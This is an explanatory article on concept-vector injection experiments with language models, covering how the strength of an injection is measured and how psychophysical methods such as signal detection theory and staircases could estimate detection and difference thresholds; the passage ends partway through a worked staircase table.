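# How Finely Language Models Can Report the Strength of Changes to Their Own Activations

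## Activations, injected concepts and the idea of a threshold

A language model turns text into numbers, transforms those numbers in many steps, and turns the result back into text. The numbers in between are its activations. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can read its activations and change them partway through a computation. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first posted in 2025) to test whether models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey added a pattern associated with a word, such as "bread", to a model's activations at a known strength, then asked the model whether it detected anything. Sometimes the model answered yes and named the word.

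Much of the discussion since then has been about whether such answers count as introspection, a term that philosophers and psychologists still dispute even for humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). A simpler question is about resolution, meaning how weak the added pattern can get before the answers no longer reflect it, and how close in strength two patterns can be before the answers no longer differ. Psychologists have asked the same things about human senses since the nineteenth century, and their field, psychophysics, has established methods for answering them.

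### From a prompt to an answer

The models discussed here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model. A vector can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions.

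The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 62 in the case of Google's open model Gemma3-27B. In each layer, attention components bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) further processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the existing vector, so each token has a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. This running total is called the residual stream. What one layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

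After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, the software picks the next token, and the computation repeats with that token added to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the top-scoring token, and at temperature 1 it draws according to the probabilities. At temperature 1, the same model with the same change to its activations can therefore answer "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, so experimenters have to measure how often it gives each answer over many runs.

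### Making a concept vector and adding it

Directions in activation space are not labelled with what they represent, so researchers usually find the one for a concept by subtraction. Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer on the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average of the activations recorded in the same way for 100 other words in place of "bread", such as desks, gondolas, laughter and vinegar. This mostly cancels what the prompts have in common, such as being a short request that calls for a reply, and leaves a concept vector for bread. Lindsey made 50 of these vectors from randomly selected words. A second method uses a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. For instance, subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for the same prompt in capital letters gives an "all caps" vector.

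The method is crude, and Lindsey concedes that a vector made this way may carry meanings besides the intended one. The main evidence that the bread vector has to do with bread is that adding enough of it makes the model start talking about bread.

Adding it is called injection, and the arithmetic is short:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream vector for a token at the chosen layer, v is the concept vector, and α is the injection strength. For an example with three numbers instead of thousands, suppose h = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0.5, 0, 1) and α = 2. The new h is (3, −1, 2.5). Raising α makes the added vector longer without changing its direction. The unit of α differs between studies because some, such as *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), first rescale v to length one. The later layers then process the altered vector as they would any other. No label marks part of it as added, and the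 word for the concept does not appear in the prompt.

It is unsurprising when a model injected with a bread vector says "bread", since the vector pushes its output towards that word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of injection in open models, makes this point when it separates identification (naming the concept) from detection (correctly answering whether there was an injection at all). A push towards "bread" does not by itself push the model towards "yes, I detect an injected thought". To detect injections correctly, the network has to compute something about whether its own state fits the context.

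### The experiment on Claude models

In Lindsey's prompt, an interpretability researcher, someone who studies the insides of neural networks, tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind. They say they will inject a thought about a specific word on half of the trials and use the other half as controls. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, the researcher asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts at the line break just before "Trial 1" and continues through every token of the model's reply.

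The study covered nine production versions of Claude, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey tested each model at strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8 and at layers spaced roughly evenly through the network, with 50 trials for every combination. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent and had to affirm an injected thought before naming the right word or a closely related one. Otherwise, a model that had already written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer the injection from its own text.

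The best models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded on about 20 percent of injection trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and the best strength, with 2 and 4 roughly tied. Ten successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 33 percent, and picking the best combination of layer and strength from those tested tends to overstate the success rate. Lindsey also stresses that the models failed on most trials.

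The 20 percent hit rate is interesting because the production models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, although this result still allows a true false alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. Base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants, show why a hit rate means little without this comparison. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the base version of Gemma3-27B reported an injection on roughly 40 percent of trials with one and 42.3 percent of trials without, so its reports gave no information about whether an injection had occurred. The base models in Lindsey's study also had fairly high false alarm rates, and none had a hit rate above its false alarm rate. Some "helpful-only" variants of Claude, which Anthropic trained to avoid refusals, also gave many false alarms.

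To check whether injected vectors simply make the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose right answer is no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and found no increase in affirmative answers. A model injected with the concept of bread might also be inclined to talk about bread, and claim to detect a thought because that is the easiest way to do so. A second version of the prompt therefore invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18 percent of 50 trials. The wording of the prompt does matter. When it left out the explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised affirmative answers from 20 percent to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

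### How success rises and falls with strength

At low strengths, the model typically replies that there is no injected thought. The stimulus seems too faint to register, a reading Lindsey mentions with the caveat that some concepts go undetected at strengths high enough for others. The model succeeds most often at strengths 2 and 4. At higher strengths, the concept dominates its replies. Under a strong "dust" injection it describes a faint speck of dust as though one were in front of it, and under "vegetables" it says that fruits and vegetables are good for it. At still higher strengths, the output is often garbled.

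The success rate rises and then falls as injection strength grows. After a weak injection the model fluently answers "no", while after a very strong one it can't answer questions. Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because Lindsey's grader counted incoherent replies as failures. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) ran a similar test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and also found that coherence decays as strength grows, but it left garbled, off-topic and hallucinated replies out of its detection rates. Excluding such replies can turn a falling curve into a flat or rising one.

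A "no" doesn't always mean that the vector had no effect. In one trial with "ocean", the model replied that it detected nothing and then added that the ocean remained calm. The injection had plainly affected the output, but not the model's answer to the question.

Detection depends on the vector's direction as well as its length. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The model didn't report any random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported them on only 9 trials in 100. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4, although the words the model named for them followed no discernible pattern. Any figure for the weakest detectable injection is therefore specific to the kind of vector, the model and the layer.

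### What Lindsey counts as introspective awareness

Lindsey sets four conditions for saying that a model's description of its internal state demonstrates introspective awareness.

1. **Accuracy:** the description has to be true.
2. **Grounding:** the description has to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to say so is accurate without being grounded.
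3. **Internality:** the causal path has to run inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written and can reread.
4. **Metacognitive representation:** the network has to register the fact about its own state before putting it into words. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it is driven to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. The reply "I am thinking about love" could come from that drive alone, with no prior recognition of anything.

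Injection deals with the second condition directly, because the experimenter sets the state and watches whether the answer changes. The rule about word order deals with the third. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth, which is that answering "yes" when asked whether a thought is present takes a step beyond just saying its content. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. Shiller (2026) calls a year of follow-up results "fairly messy" in *LLM Introspection*.

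### Detecting a change and telling two changes apart

Even if the experiment succeeds on all four counts, and the model outputs "yes" for every strong injection and "no" for every control trial, it may register nothing about the strength of what it detected. It could work like a smoke alarm, which makes the same noise for burnt toast as for a house fire.

The absolute threshold is the weakest stimulus that an observer detects at a stated level of performance. In a classic example, a person sits with eyes closed and one palm up, and an experimenter sometimes lays a small weight on the palm and sometimes only pretends to. The person doesn't feel a grain of rice but does feel a coin, and somewhere between them is a weight that the person reports half the time. That weight is the absolute threshold if the stated level is half the time, which is one common choice, though the level is a convention.

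Now the experimenter puts a stack of ten coins on the person's palm, takes it away, puts down a stack of eleven, and asks which was heavier. The person feels both stacks easily but may still have to guess. Comparing ten with twenty is easy. The difference threshold is the smallest difference the person gets right at a stated rate, say three times in four. It can't be worked out from the absolute threshold alone, because two people who can both only just feel a grain of sand could differ a good deal at comparing stacks of coins.

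For a language model, injection strengths take the place of physical weights. The absolute threshold is the weakest injection that the model can distinguish from control trials at the stated level. The difference threshold is the smallest gap between two strengths, such as 4 and 5, at which the model can reliably identify the stronger. Lindsey's experiment bears on the absolute threshold but was not designed to measure the difference threshold. Each trial contained at most one injection, the model was asked whether there was a thought and what it was about, and the strengths doubled at each step. Success rates cannot replace a direct comparison of two strengths. Opus 4.1 succeeded about equally often at strengths 2 and 4, so its success rate alone does not distinguish them.

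Experiments on humans and on models both measure answers, which depend on what reaches the observer and on how ready the observer is to say yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing a direction that underlies refusals from Gemma3-27B's activations raised detection at strength 2 from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose only from zero to 7.3 percent. The injections were unchanged, so many of the original "no" answers can't have been due to a signal too weak for the network to use.

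Whether a model's answer is introspective is a separate question from how finely it tracks strength. A kitchen scale has a smallest weight it registers and a smallest difference it can display, and we can measure both without assuming the scale is aware. Similarly, a researcher who accepts Lindsey's four conditions and one who thinks the model is merely reacting to a disturbance can run the same trials and get the same thresholds.

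## What the strength of a perturbation means

Lindsey's best results came at strengths 2 and 4, but other studies define strength differently. His strength 4 is four times a raw concept vector, whatever that vector's length. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, an experiment on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, strength 4 is an added vector with a length of exactly 4. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), it is a vector four times as long as a typical activation at the chosen layer. A threshold of 4 could therefore be a much larger or smaller change in one study than in another.

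### Five ways to measure one injection

The length of a vector, also called its norm and written ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The simplest unit of strength ignores length and counts multiples of the raw difference vector, as Lindsey does. Strength 1 adds the "bread" vector once, which moves the activations roughly as far as the topic of bread normally does at that point. But the length of the raw vector varies by concept, layer and model. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* tried raw strengths of 3.5 to 6 in Qwen3-235B and settled on 7 to 10 in Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody can tell from those figures alone whether the Llama model needs a stronger perturbation or just has shorter concept vectors.

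A second option is to rescale every concept vector to length one, so that α is the length of the added vector. This makes concepts comparable, but the length of the residual stream they are added to still varies. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that it grows with depth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this growth to explain why the same coefficient has different effects at different layers of Gemma 2 2B, where large coefficients did damage in the early layers.

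Useful coefficients vary even more between models than between layers. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), they ranged from 8 to 14 in a Llama model and from 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. The paper attributes this mainly to different conventions for vector length. But its formula already divides each vector by its length, so longer activations in Gemma seem a more likely explanation.

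The third unit is the length of the injection as a fraction of the length of the stream:

h ← h + c‖h‖v̂

Here v̂ is the concept vector scaled to length one and c is the fraction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adopts this formula because a single fixed α would be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. Studies measure ‖h‖ differently. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, use the length of the token they inject into, while Rubin and colleagues use the median over the tokens of nine ordinary sentences. The two methods give similar values if all tokens at a layer have similar lengths. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found a spread of 2 to 4 percent in seven models, two of them from the Gemma family. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through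 Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found a much larger spread in Gemma at most layers, so the choice may matter in that family.

A fourth unit compares the injection with the normal variation of activations along the same direction. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, derives it as a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The matrix Σ describes how much each entry of the activation varies across contexts and how the entries vary together. If all entries varied independently with the same standard deviation σ, the formula would reduce to α/σ for a vector of length one. For example, if σ were 2, an injection of length 6 would shift the activation by three standard deviations.

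The same perturbation can look small as a fraction of the activation's length and large in standard deviations. OLMo 3 32B, the open model that Rubin and colleagues studied, has 5,120 entries per activation. If its activations were centred on zero and spread evenly over all directions, their standard deviation along any one direction would be their length divided by √5,120, or about a seventy-second of their length. Adding a vector a tenth as long as the activation would then shift it by about seven standard deviations. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the actual number depends on the concept and on the sample of text from which a researcher estimates Σ.

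The fifth unit is the distance between class centroids, where a centroid is the average activation for a group of texts. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) collected 500 short statements expressing a personality trait and 500 expressing its opposite. Their unit is half the distance between the two centroids. They wanted a scale tied to meaning because a search in arbitrary units can miss the best strength if that strength is, say, 10,000 units.

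### Converting between the units

Suppose a researcher injects the "bread" vector at four times its raw length, first at an early layer and then at a late one. The lengths in this example are invented.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the raw "bread" vector | 10 | 20 |
| Length of the residual stream | 50 | 200 |
| Length of the injection at 4 times the raw vector | 40 | 80 |
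| The same injection as a fraction of the stream | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The early injection has a strength of 4 in raw units, 40 in unit-length terms and 0.8 as a fraction. If the researcher wants to use "the same strength" at the late layer, the length of the added vector depends on which measure they hold fixed. It is 80 if they keep the raw multiple at 4, 40 if they keep the length the same, and 160 if they keep the fraction the same.

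Choices like this can produce a finding by themselves. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured how easily concept vectors changed the output of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The raw vectors ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the length of the stream, with no clear relation to model size, so the same coefficient made a change more than twice as large, relative to the stream, in some models as in others. Larger models appeared easier to steer when the measurements used raw units, one fixed layer and strength, and a simple score for the effect. Correcting any one of those three choices removed the trend.

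Expressing strength as a fraction makes studies easier to compare, but equal fractions don't necessarily have equal effects, as both Wu and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues warn. Rubin and colleagues injected vectors four times the typical length for their layer and asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered. The model was right on 89.6 percent of trials with injections at layer 0 and 37.7 percent at layer 6.

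Whether a model reports a perturbation also depends on the perturbation's direction. Zou and colleagues injected vectors five times as long as the residual stream into Gemma-3-12B and asked which of ten positions they had altered. The model was right on 84 percent of trials with concept vectors and on none of 180,000 trials with random vectors of the same relative length. The researchers had chosen the concepts that worked best beforehand, which widens the gap, but the model essentially never reported the random vectors.

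### A ceiling set by arithmetic

If length doesn't determine the effect, researchers can calibrate strength by the effect itself. Researchers in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, did this in a 2026 study of five open models. They gave each model a conversation containing labelled examples of injections, then asked it to label a new one, for instance as low, medium or high in strength.

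Their calibration starts from the injection's length as a fraction of the stream's length. While the model runs, the software multiplies a concept vector of length one by the stream's current length at each token, so the injection is the same fraction of the stream at every token, even if some tokens have longer activations than others.

The second step is to find the largest fraction that the model can take. The researchers injected the vector at every token of the user's message while asking simple arithmetic questions with one-token answers, and counted how often the model's top-scoring token was correct. A binary search then narrowed down the limit. It tries a strength in the middle of a range, moves to the upper half if the model still gets enough answers right and to the lower half if it doesn't, and repeats this until the range is small. The researchers ran the search separately for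 every combination of model, concept and layer, and expressed all strengths as multiples of the result:

h ← h + s·c_max·‖h‖·v̂

Here c_max is the ceiling from the search and s is the strength reported in the study. If the ceiling for "bread" at some layer is 0.8 and the stream has length 50, then s = 0.5 adds a vector of length 20.

Some ceiling is necessary because a model that can't answer any question also can't answer one about its activations. Lindsey calls the state of a model under very strong injections "brain damage". Errors in that state can't be used to judge how finely the model can register strength. The state also begins at different fractions in different models, so one model might be working normally at a fraction where another is close to producing garbled text.

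But strength measured relative to a behavioural ceiling depends on the model's robustness as well as the size of the injection. For example, two models might both begin to detect an injection at 0.2 of the length of the stream, but the first fails at arithmetic above 0.4 and the second above 0.8. In units of the ceiling, their absolute thresholds are 0.5 and 0.25, so the second looks twice as sensitive even though both begin to detect injections at the same size.

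The ceiling also depends on the task used to set it. The SPAR researchers used arithmetic, but they got the best results on another task, naming the region of the network where an injection took place, at 1.75 times the ceiling in Qwen3-32B and 1.5 times in Qwen3-8B. Those models could evidently still learn from examples and give a one-word answer after their arithmetic had started to fail. Blas and colleagues instead raised the strength in whole steps until the text became less fluent, for example when its average score from a grammar classifier fell below 95 percent of the score without an injection. The two limits may differ, since a model might make arithmetic errors while still writing fluently, or the reverse.

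Measuring strength relative to each concept's ceiling also complicates comparisons between concepts. If the ceiling is 0.4 for "soup" and 1.0 for "justice", an injection of "soup" at its full ceiling is shorter than one of "justice" at half. The SPAR study tested models on concepts that had not appeared in the examples, so a correct "high" might reflect how much an injection disturbs the model's processing as well as how long the vector is. Both would be interesting abilities, but only the second is sensitivity to length. The search for each ceiling can also give a wrong value, because it assumes that accuracy falls steadily as strength rises, and because the researchers used a fixed minimum or maximum when the ceiling lay outside the range they searched.

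### What later layers do to the injection

All of these units describe the vector at the layer where it enters. The answer takes shape many layers later, and the perturbation changes on the way. *Detecting the Disturbance* followed it through Llama 3.1 8B by comparing a run that had an injection with an otherwise identical run that had none. At each layer, the experimenters subtracted one residual stream from the other and measured how much of the difference still pointed along the injected direction:

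p = (h_injected − h_baseline)·v̂

At the injection layer, p equals α. After that it decayed roughly exponentially, losing a similar proportion at each layer. Because the stream is a running total, p would have stayed at α if the later layers had added the same vectors in both runs, so they must have added something that partly cancelled the injection.

In the same experiment, the two streams gradually came to point in nearly the same direction again. This is weaker evidence of cancellation, because each layer adds much the same material to both runs, which shrinks any original difference relative to the total. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the stream grows by a factor of 4.4, so an injection that started at half the stream's length would end at about 11 percent of it even if none of the injection were cancelled.

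The experimenters' conclusion that the network removes the perturbation is true of the original direction, but information about the injection can survive in other forms. Fonseca Rivera reports that in models fine-tuned to detect injections, later layers turn many different injected vectors towards one shared direction. Attention can also copy traces to other tokens. Rubin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which of nine sentences had received an injection, using only the activation at a later token. In networks with random weights, the classifier was right 21.5 percent of the time after 256 further tokens, compared with 10.9 percent when there was no injection. So p measures how much of the original push remains, which can be much less than the information about the injection that remains in the network.

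In most current transformers, the attention components and the MLP in each layer read a normalised copy of the stream, while the stream itself keeps accumulating. The copy is made by dividing the vector by a measure of its overall size and adjusting each entry by a learned weight. The components therefore receive the injected vector as a share of the whole, and since that share can't exceed one, very strong injections may become hard to tell apart.

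Whether one injection is twice as strong as another may depend on where in the model their strength is measured. If the later layers shrink every injection by the same factor, a vector of length 4 is still twice as strong as one of length 2 when the model forms its answer. If they cancel a larger share of long vectors than of short ones, the first vector is by then less than twice as strong as the second.

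### Why ratios depend on the scale

Weber's law, a nineteenth-century generalisation about human senses, holds that the difference threshold is a constant fraction of the weaker stimulus, which psychologists call the pedestal. If a person can just tell 10 coins from 11, they should just be able to tell 20 from about 22. The Weber fraction, the threshold divided by the pedestal, is 0.1 in both cases.

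Multiplying every strength by the same number does not change this fraction. For one concept at one layer of one model, with tokens of equal length, a researcher therefore gets the same fraction using raw multiples, lengths, fractions of the stream or multiples of a ceiling. The choice of unit can matter when a comparison involves more than one concept. Suppose one sentence receives "bread" at 4 times a raw vector of length 10, and another receives "dust" at 5 times a raw vector of length 7. The second is stronger in raw multiples (5 against 4), but the first is stronger in length (40 against 35), so the answer the experimenter marks as correct depends on the unit.

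Other changes of scale affect the ratios. In the table below, an imaginary model needs a difference of 0.5 at a pedestal of 2, 1 at a pedestal of 4 and 2 at a pedestal of 8, so it obeys Weber's law exactly on the α scale. The other rows express the same three results on different scales.

| Scale | Pedestals | Thresholds | Weber fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 2, 4, 8 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
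| α + 2 | 4, 6, 10 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.13, 0.17, 0.20 |
| log₂ α | 1, 2, 3 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.32, 0.16, 0.11 |
| α² | 4, 16, 64 | 2.25, 9, 36 | 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 |

The second row shows why ratios need a true zero. Twenty degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as ten, because zero on that scale doesn't mean an absence of heat. The length of an injected vector does have a true zero, since α = 0 means no injection. Lengths also add, so injecting a vector of length 2 and then one of length 3 in the same direction gives 5. However, the stream may already have a component along the "bread" direction before the injection, because the text mentions food or for no obvious reason. If the network responds to the total along that direction, the relevant quantity is α plus the existing component, and a law that holds for one of these quantities will fail for the other.

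On the logarithmic scale, the thresholds are equal, so they are no longer proportional to the pedestal. Conversely, a model that always needs a difference of 0.5 in α, whatever the pedestal, violates Weber's law on the scale of α but obeys it on the scale of 2^α, with a Weber fraction of 0.41.

Squaring the length is less drastic. A constant Weber fraction stays constant, but its value changes, here from 0.25 to 0.56, so two studies can report different fractions just because one of them uses squared lengths. Squaring can also make a constant threshold appear to grow with the pedestal. A threshold of 0.5 becomes 2.25 at a pedestal of 2² and 4.25 at a pedestal of 4², though this growth is too slow to satisfy Weber's law.

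The same mathematics applies to whatever scale the network uses internally. Suppose an injection of strength α produces an internal response φ(α), plus noise of constant size σ. Two strengths are distinguishable when their responses differ by about σ, so the difference threshold is roughly σ/φ′(α), where φ′ is the slope of the response. If the response is linear, the threshold is the same at every strength. If the response grows with the square root of α, so does the threshold. If the response is logarithmic, the threshold is proportional to α, which is Weber's law.

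Wu and colleagues derive a logarithmic code for how a model represents written numbers. They assume that small numbers are more common in text than large ones, with frequency proportional to 1/n, and that training rewards a model for telling apart the numbers it sees most often. The best code under those assumptions is logarithmic, though they present it as an idealised optimum that real models only partly follow. Injection strengths have no comparable frequencies in ordinary training text, so the derivation gives no reason to expect a logarithmic response to them. Only measuring thresholds on a scale fixed in advance can show whether the response is logarithmic.

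## How psychometric curves and staircases estimate a threshold

Near a threshold, an observer can answer the same question differently from one trial to the next, so no single answer shows where the threshold is. Psychologists collect many answers at different stimulus strengths and estimate the threshold from how the answers change. They developed these methods for people, and some of the assumptions fail for language models.

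### The curve and its four numbers

A psychometric function gives the rate of some response at each strength x. In a detection task, x is the strength of the stimulus and the response is usually "yes". In a comparison task, x is the difference between two strengths and the response is the right answer. The curve is usually S-shaped:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x)

F rises from 0 to 1 and is often the logistic curve, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(x − θ))). A computer searches for the values of γ, λ, θ and β that make the observed answers most probable.

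The guess rate γ is the value at which the curve starts. With two options it should be 1/2, and in the test by Rubin and colleagues, where the model picks one of nine sentences, it should be 1/9. In a yes/no task it is the false alarm rate. However, models don't always guess when they can't detect a change. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added random noise to a model's activations on one of two sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Olmo3.1-32B started below 50 percent because it answered "neither" when the noise was weak.

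The lapse rate λ is the gap between 100 percent and the level where the curve flattens out. People lapse when they blink or press the wrong key. A model might lapse by refusing the question or by consistently misreading one wording of the prompt. If the fitted formula leaves out λ, a few errors on easy trials can make the fitted curve shallower than the true one.

The threshold θ is the strength at which the curve is halfway between its floor and its ceiling. With a guess rate of 50 percent and a lapse rate of 4 percent, the halfway point is 73 percent correct. Many researchers instead report the strength at which accuracy reaches a fixed level, such as 75 percent. The slope β describes how quickly accuracy rises with strength around the threshold. If the slope is steep, a small increase in strength takes the model from guessing to nearly always being right.

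A fitted curve can suggest a threshold or a gradual response that the data don't show. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether a tool would help in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and graded the evidence for "yes" from −3 to +3. They could estimate the 50 percent point well enough to use in 21 models, but in 9 of those the observed rate of "yes" never reached 50 percent, so the point existed only on the fitted curve. A step from one rate to another also predicted new answers as well as the logistic curve did. The models were responding to whether the tool helped or harmed, and only slightly to how much, which would not have been clear from the smooth curve alone.

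### Sensitivity and the readiness to say yes

In a yes/no task, the 50 percent point depends on how ready the observer is to say yes. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from sensitivity. It assumes that every trial gives the observer some amount of evidence, which varies even when there is no signal, and that a signal raises the average. The observer says yes when the evidence exceeds a fixed level, the criterion. If the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread on both kinds of trial, the hit rate H and the false alarm rate FA give both quantities:

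d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Suppose one model reports an injection on 84 percent of trials that have one and 16 percent of trials that don't. Its d′ is 2 and its criterion c is 0. A more cautious model reports an injection on 50 percent of trials that have one and 2.3 percent of trials that don't. Its d′ is also 2, but its criterion is 1. Both models separate the two kinds of trial equally well, yet the injection is exactly at the second model's 50 percent threshold and far above the first model's. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that a model that always reports a change has a perfect hit rate and a d′ of 0.

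The formula breaks down when a model gives no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to each number of trials. With 20 hits in 100 injection trials, this gives a d′ of about 1.7 if there are no false alarms in 100 control trials, and about 2.5 if there are none in 1,000. The model may be the same in both cases, so a study with few control trials can't precisely measure the sensitivity of a very cautious model. Estimates from small samples are imprecise even without this problem. In a simulation for his experiment, Ferrara found that 32 test items would give a 95 percent confidence interval about 1.2 units of d′ wide.

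The theory also assumes that the signal adds evidence without shifting the criterion. This mostly holds for lights and tones, but an injected vector can shift the criterion because it changes the same activations that produce the answer. Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model by adding a vector to its activations. TheVECTOR raised the share of test cases in which the model chose to call a tool from 37 to 55 percent, while its accuracy fell slightly. If an injected concept vector similarly made "yes" more likely, it would raise the hit rate but not the false alarm rate, since the control trials have no injection. The calculated d′ would then go up even if the model had detected nothing. Unrelated questions whose answer is "no", like those in Lindsey's experiment, can reveal this bias.

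### Why forced choice helps

In a two-way forced choice, the experimenter perturbs one of two sentences, or both at different strengths, and the model has to pick one, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't favour either sentence.

The same theory gives a formula for d′. Suppose the sentence with the signal produces evidence with an average of d′ and the other sentence produces evidence with an average of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The observer picks the sentence with more evidence. The difference between the two amounts has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent quantities add. The observer is right whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. Turning this round gives:

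d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

At 75 percent correct, d′ is 0.95. There is no such simple formula for nine sentences, because the evidence for the correct one must exceed the evidence for each of the other eight.

A model can still favor one position in a forced-choice test. If it usually answers "sentence 1", its score understates its sensitivity. *Detecting the Disturbance*, which asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two sentences had the stronger injection, first measured the model's preference on trials with no injection and subtracted it from the later results. Another option is to run every pair twice, with the stronger injection in each position once.

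The accuracy level that a staircase targets also affects the threshold. For the best possible linear reader of the activations, d′ equals the signal-to-noise ratio given earlier, which *Steering Awareness* (2025) also derives. This ratio grows in proportion to injection strength, and the reader would need an injection 1.5 times as strong to be right 79.4 percent of the time as to be right 70.7 percent of the time. Two studies of the same model could therefore report thresholds that differ by a factor of 1.5 because they used different staircases. Observer efficiency compares a model with the best reader by squaring the ratio of their d′ values, so a model with a d′ of 1 where the best reader reaches 5 has an efficiency of (1/5)², or 4 percent.

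### Fixed strengths and staircases

The simplest way to measure the curve is the method of constant stimuli. The experimenter chooses a handful of strengths beforehand, presents each many times in random order, and fits a curve to the results. This method takes many trials, perhaps more than 100 at each of five or more strengths according to *Psychophysical measurements in children*, and many of them are at strengths where the observer is nearly always right or only guessing.

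A staircase puts most of the trials near the threshold instead. In the simplest version, the difference gets smaller after every right answer and larger after every wrong one, by the same amount. If p is the probability of a right answer, the staircase settles where steps down and steps up are equally likely:

p = 1 − p, so p = 0.5

This rule works in a yes/no task, where it tracks the strength that the observer reports half the time. It doesn't work in a two-way forced choice, because an observer who can't tell the two apart is also right half the time. The staircase shrinks the difference until the observer is guessing, then wanders at random. Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* that an earlier study of acceleration in a real car used this rule, so its thresholds may not be differences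 that drivers could reliably feel. The rule would work with nine options, because guessing would be right only 11 percent of the time.

Levitt's 1971 solution, described in *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a software toolbox for hearing tests, is to require more than one right answer before each step down. In the two-down-one-up version, the difference shrinks after two right answers in a row and grows after any wrong one. At each new level there are three possible outcomes:

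- right, then right, with probability p² (step down)
- right, then wrong, with probability p(1 − p) (step up)
- wrong at once, with probability 1 − p (step up)

The probabilities of the two ways of stepping up add to 1 − p². The staircase balances where p² = 1 − p², so p² = 1/2 and p = √(1/2), or 70.7 percent. If a step down requires three right answers in a row, the condition is p³ = 1/2, which gives p = 79.4 percent. These levels correspond to d′ values of 0.77 and 1.16.

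Another solution keeps the one-up-one-down rule but makes the steps unequal. The staircase settles where its average movement is zero, which happens when (step up) × (1 − p) = (step down) × p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. If steps up are three times as large as steps down, it settles at 75 percent correct. Lilljebjörn and colleagues made steps up twice as large, which gives 67 percent.

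### A staircase on injection strength

Suppose an experimenter injects the "bread" vector into two sentences, one at strength 4 and the other higher, and asks a model which injection is stronger. The experimenter starts with a difference of 3 and changes it in steps of 1, following the two-down-one-up rule. The answers below are invented.

| Trials | Strengths | Answers | New difference |
|---|---|---|---|
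| 1–2 | 4 and 7 | right, right | 2 |
| 3–4 | 4 and 6 | right, wrong | 3 |
| 5–6 | 4 and 7 | right, right | 2 |
| 7–8 | 4 and 6 | right, right | 1 |
| 9–10 | 4 and 5 | right, wrong | 2 |
| 11–12 | 4 and 6 | right, right | 1 |

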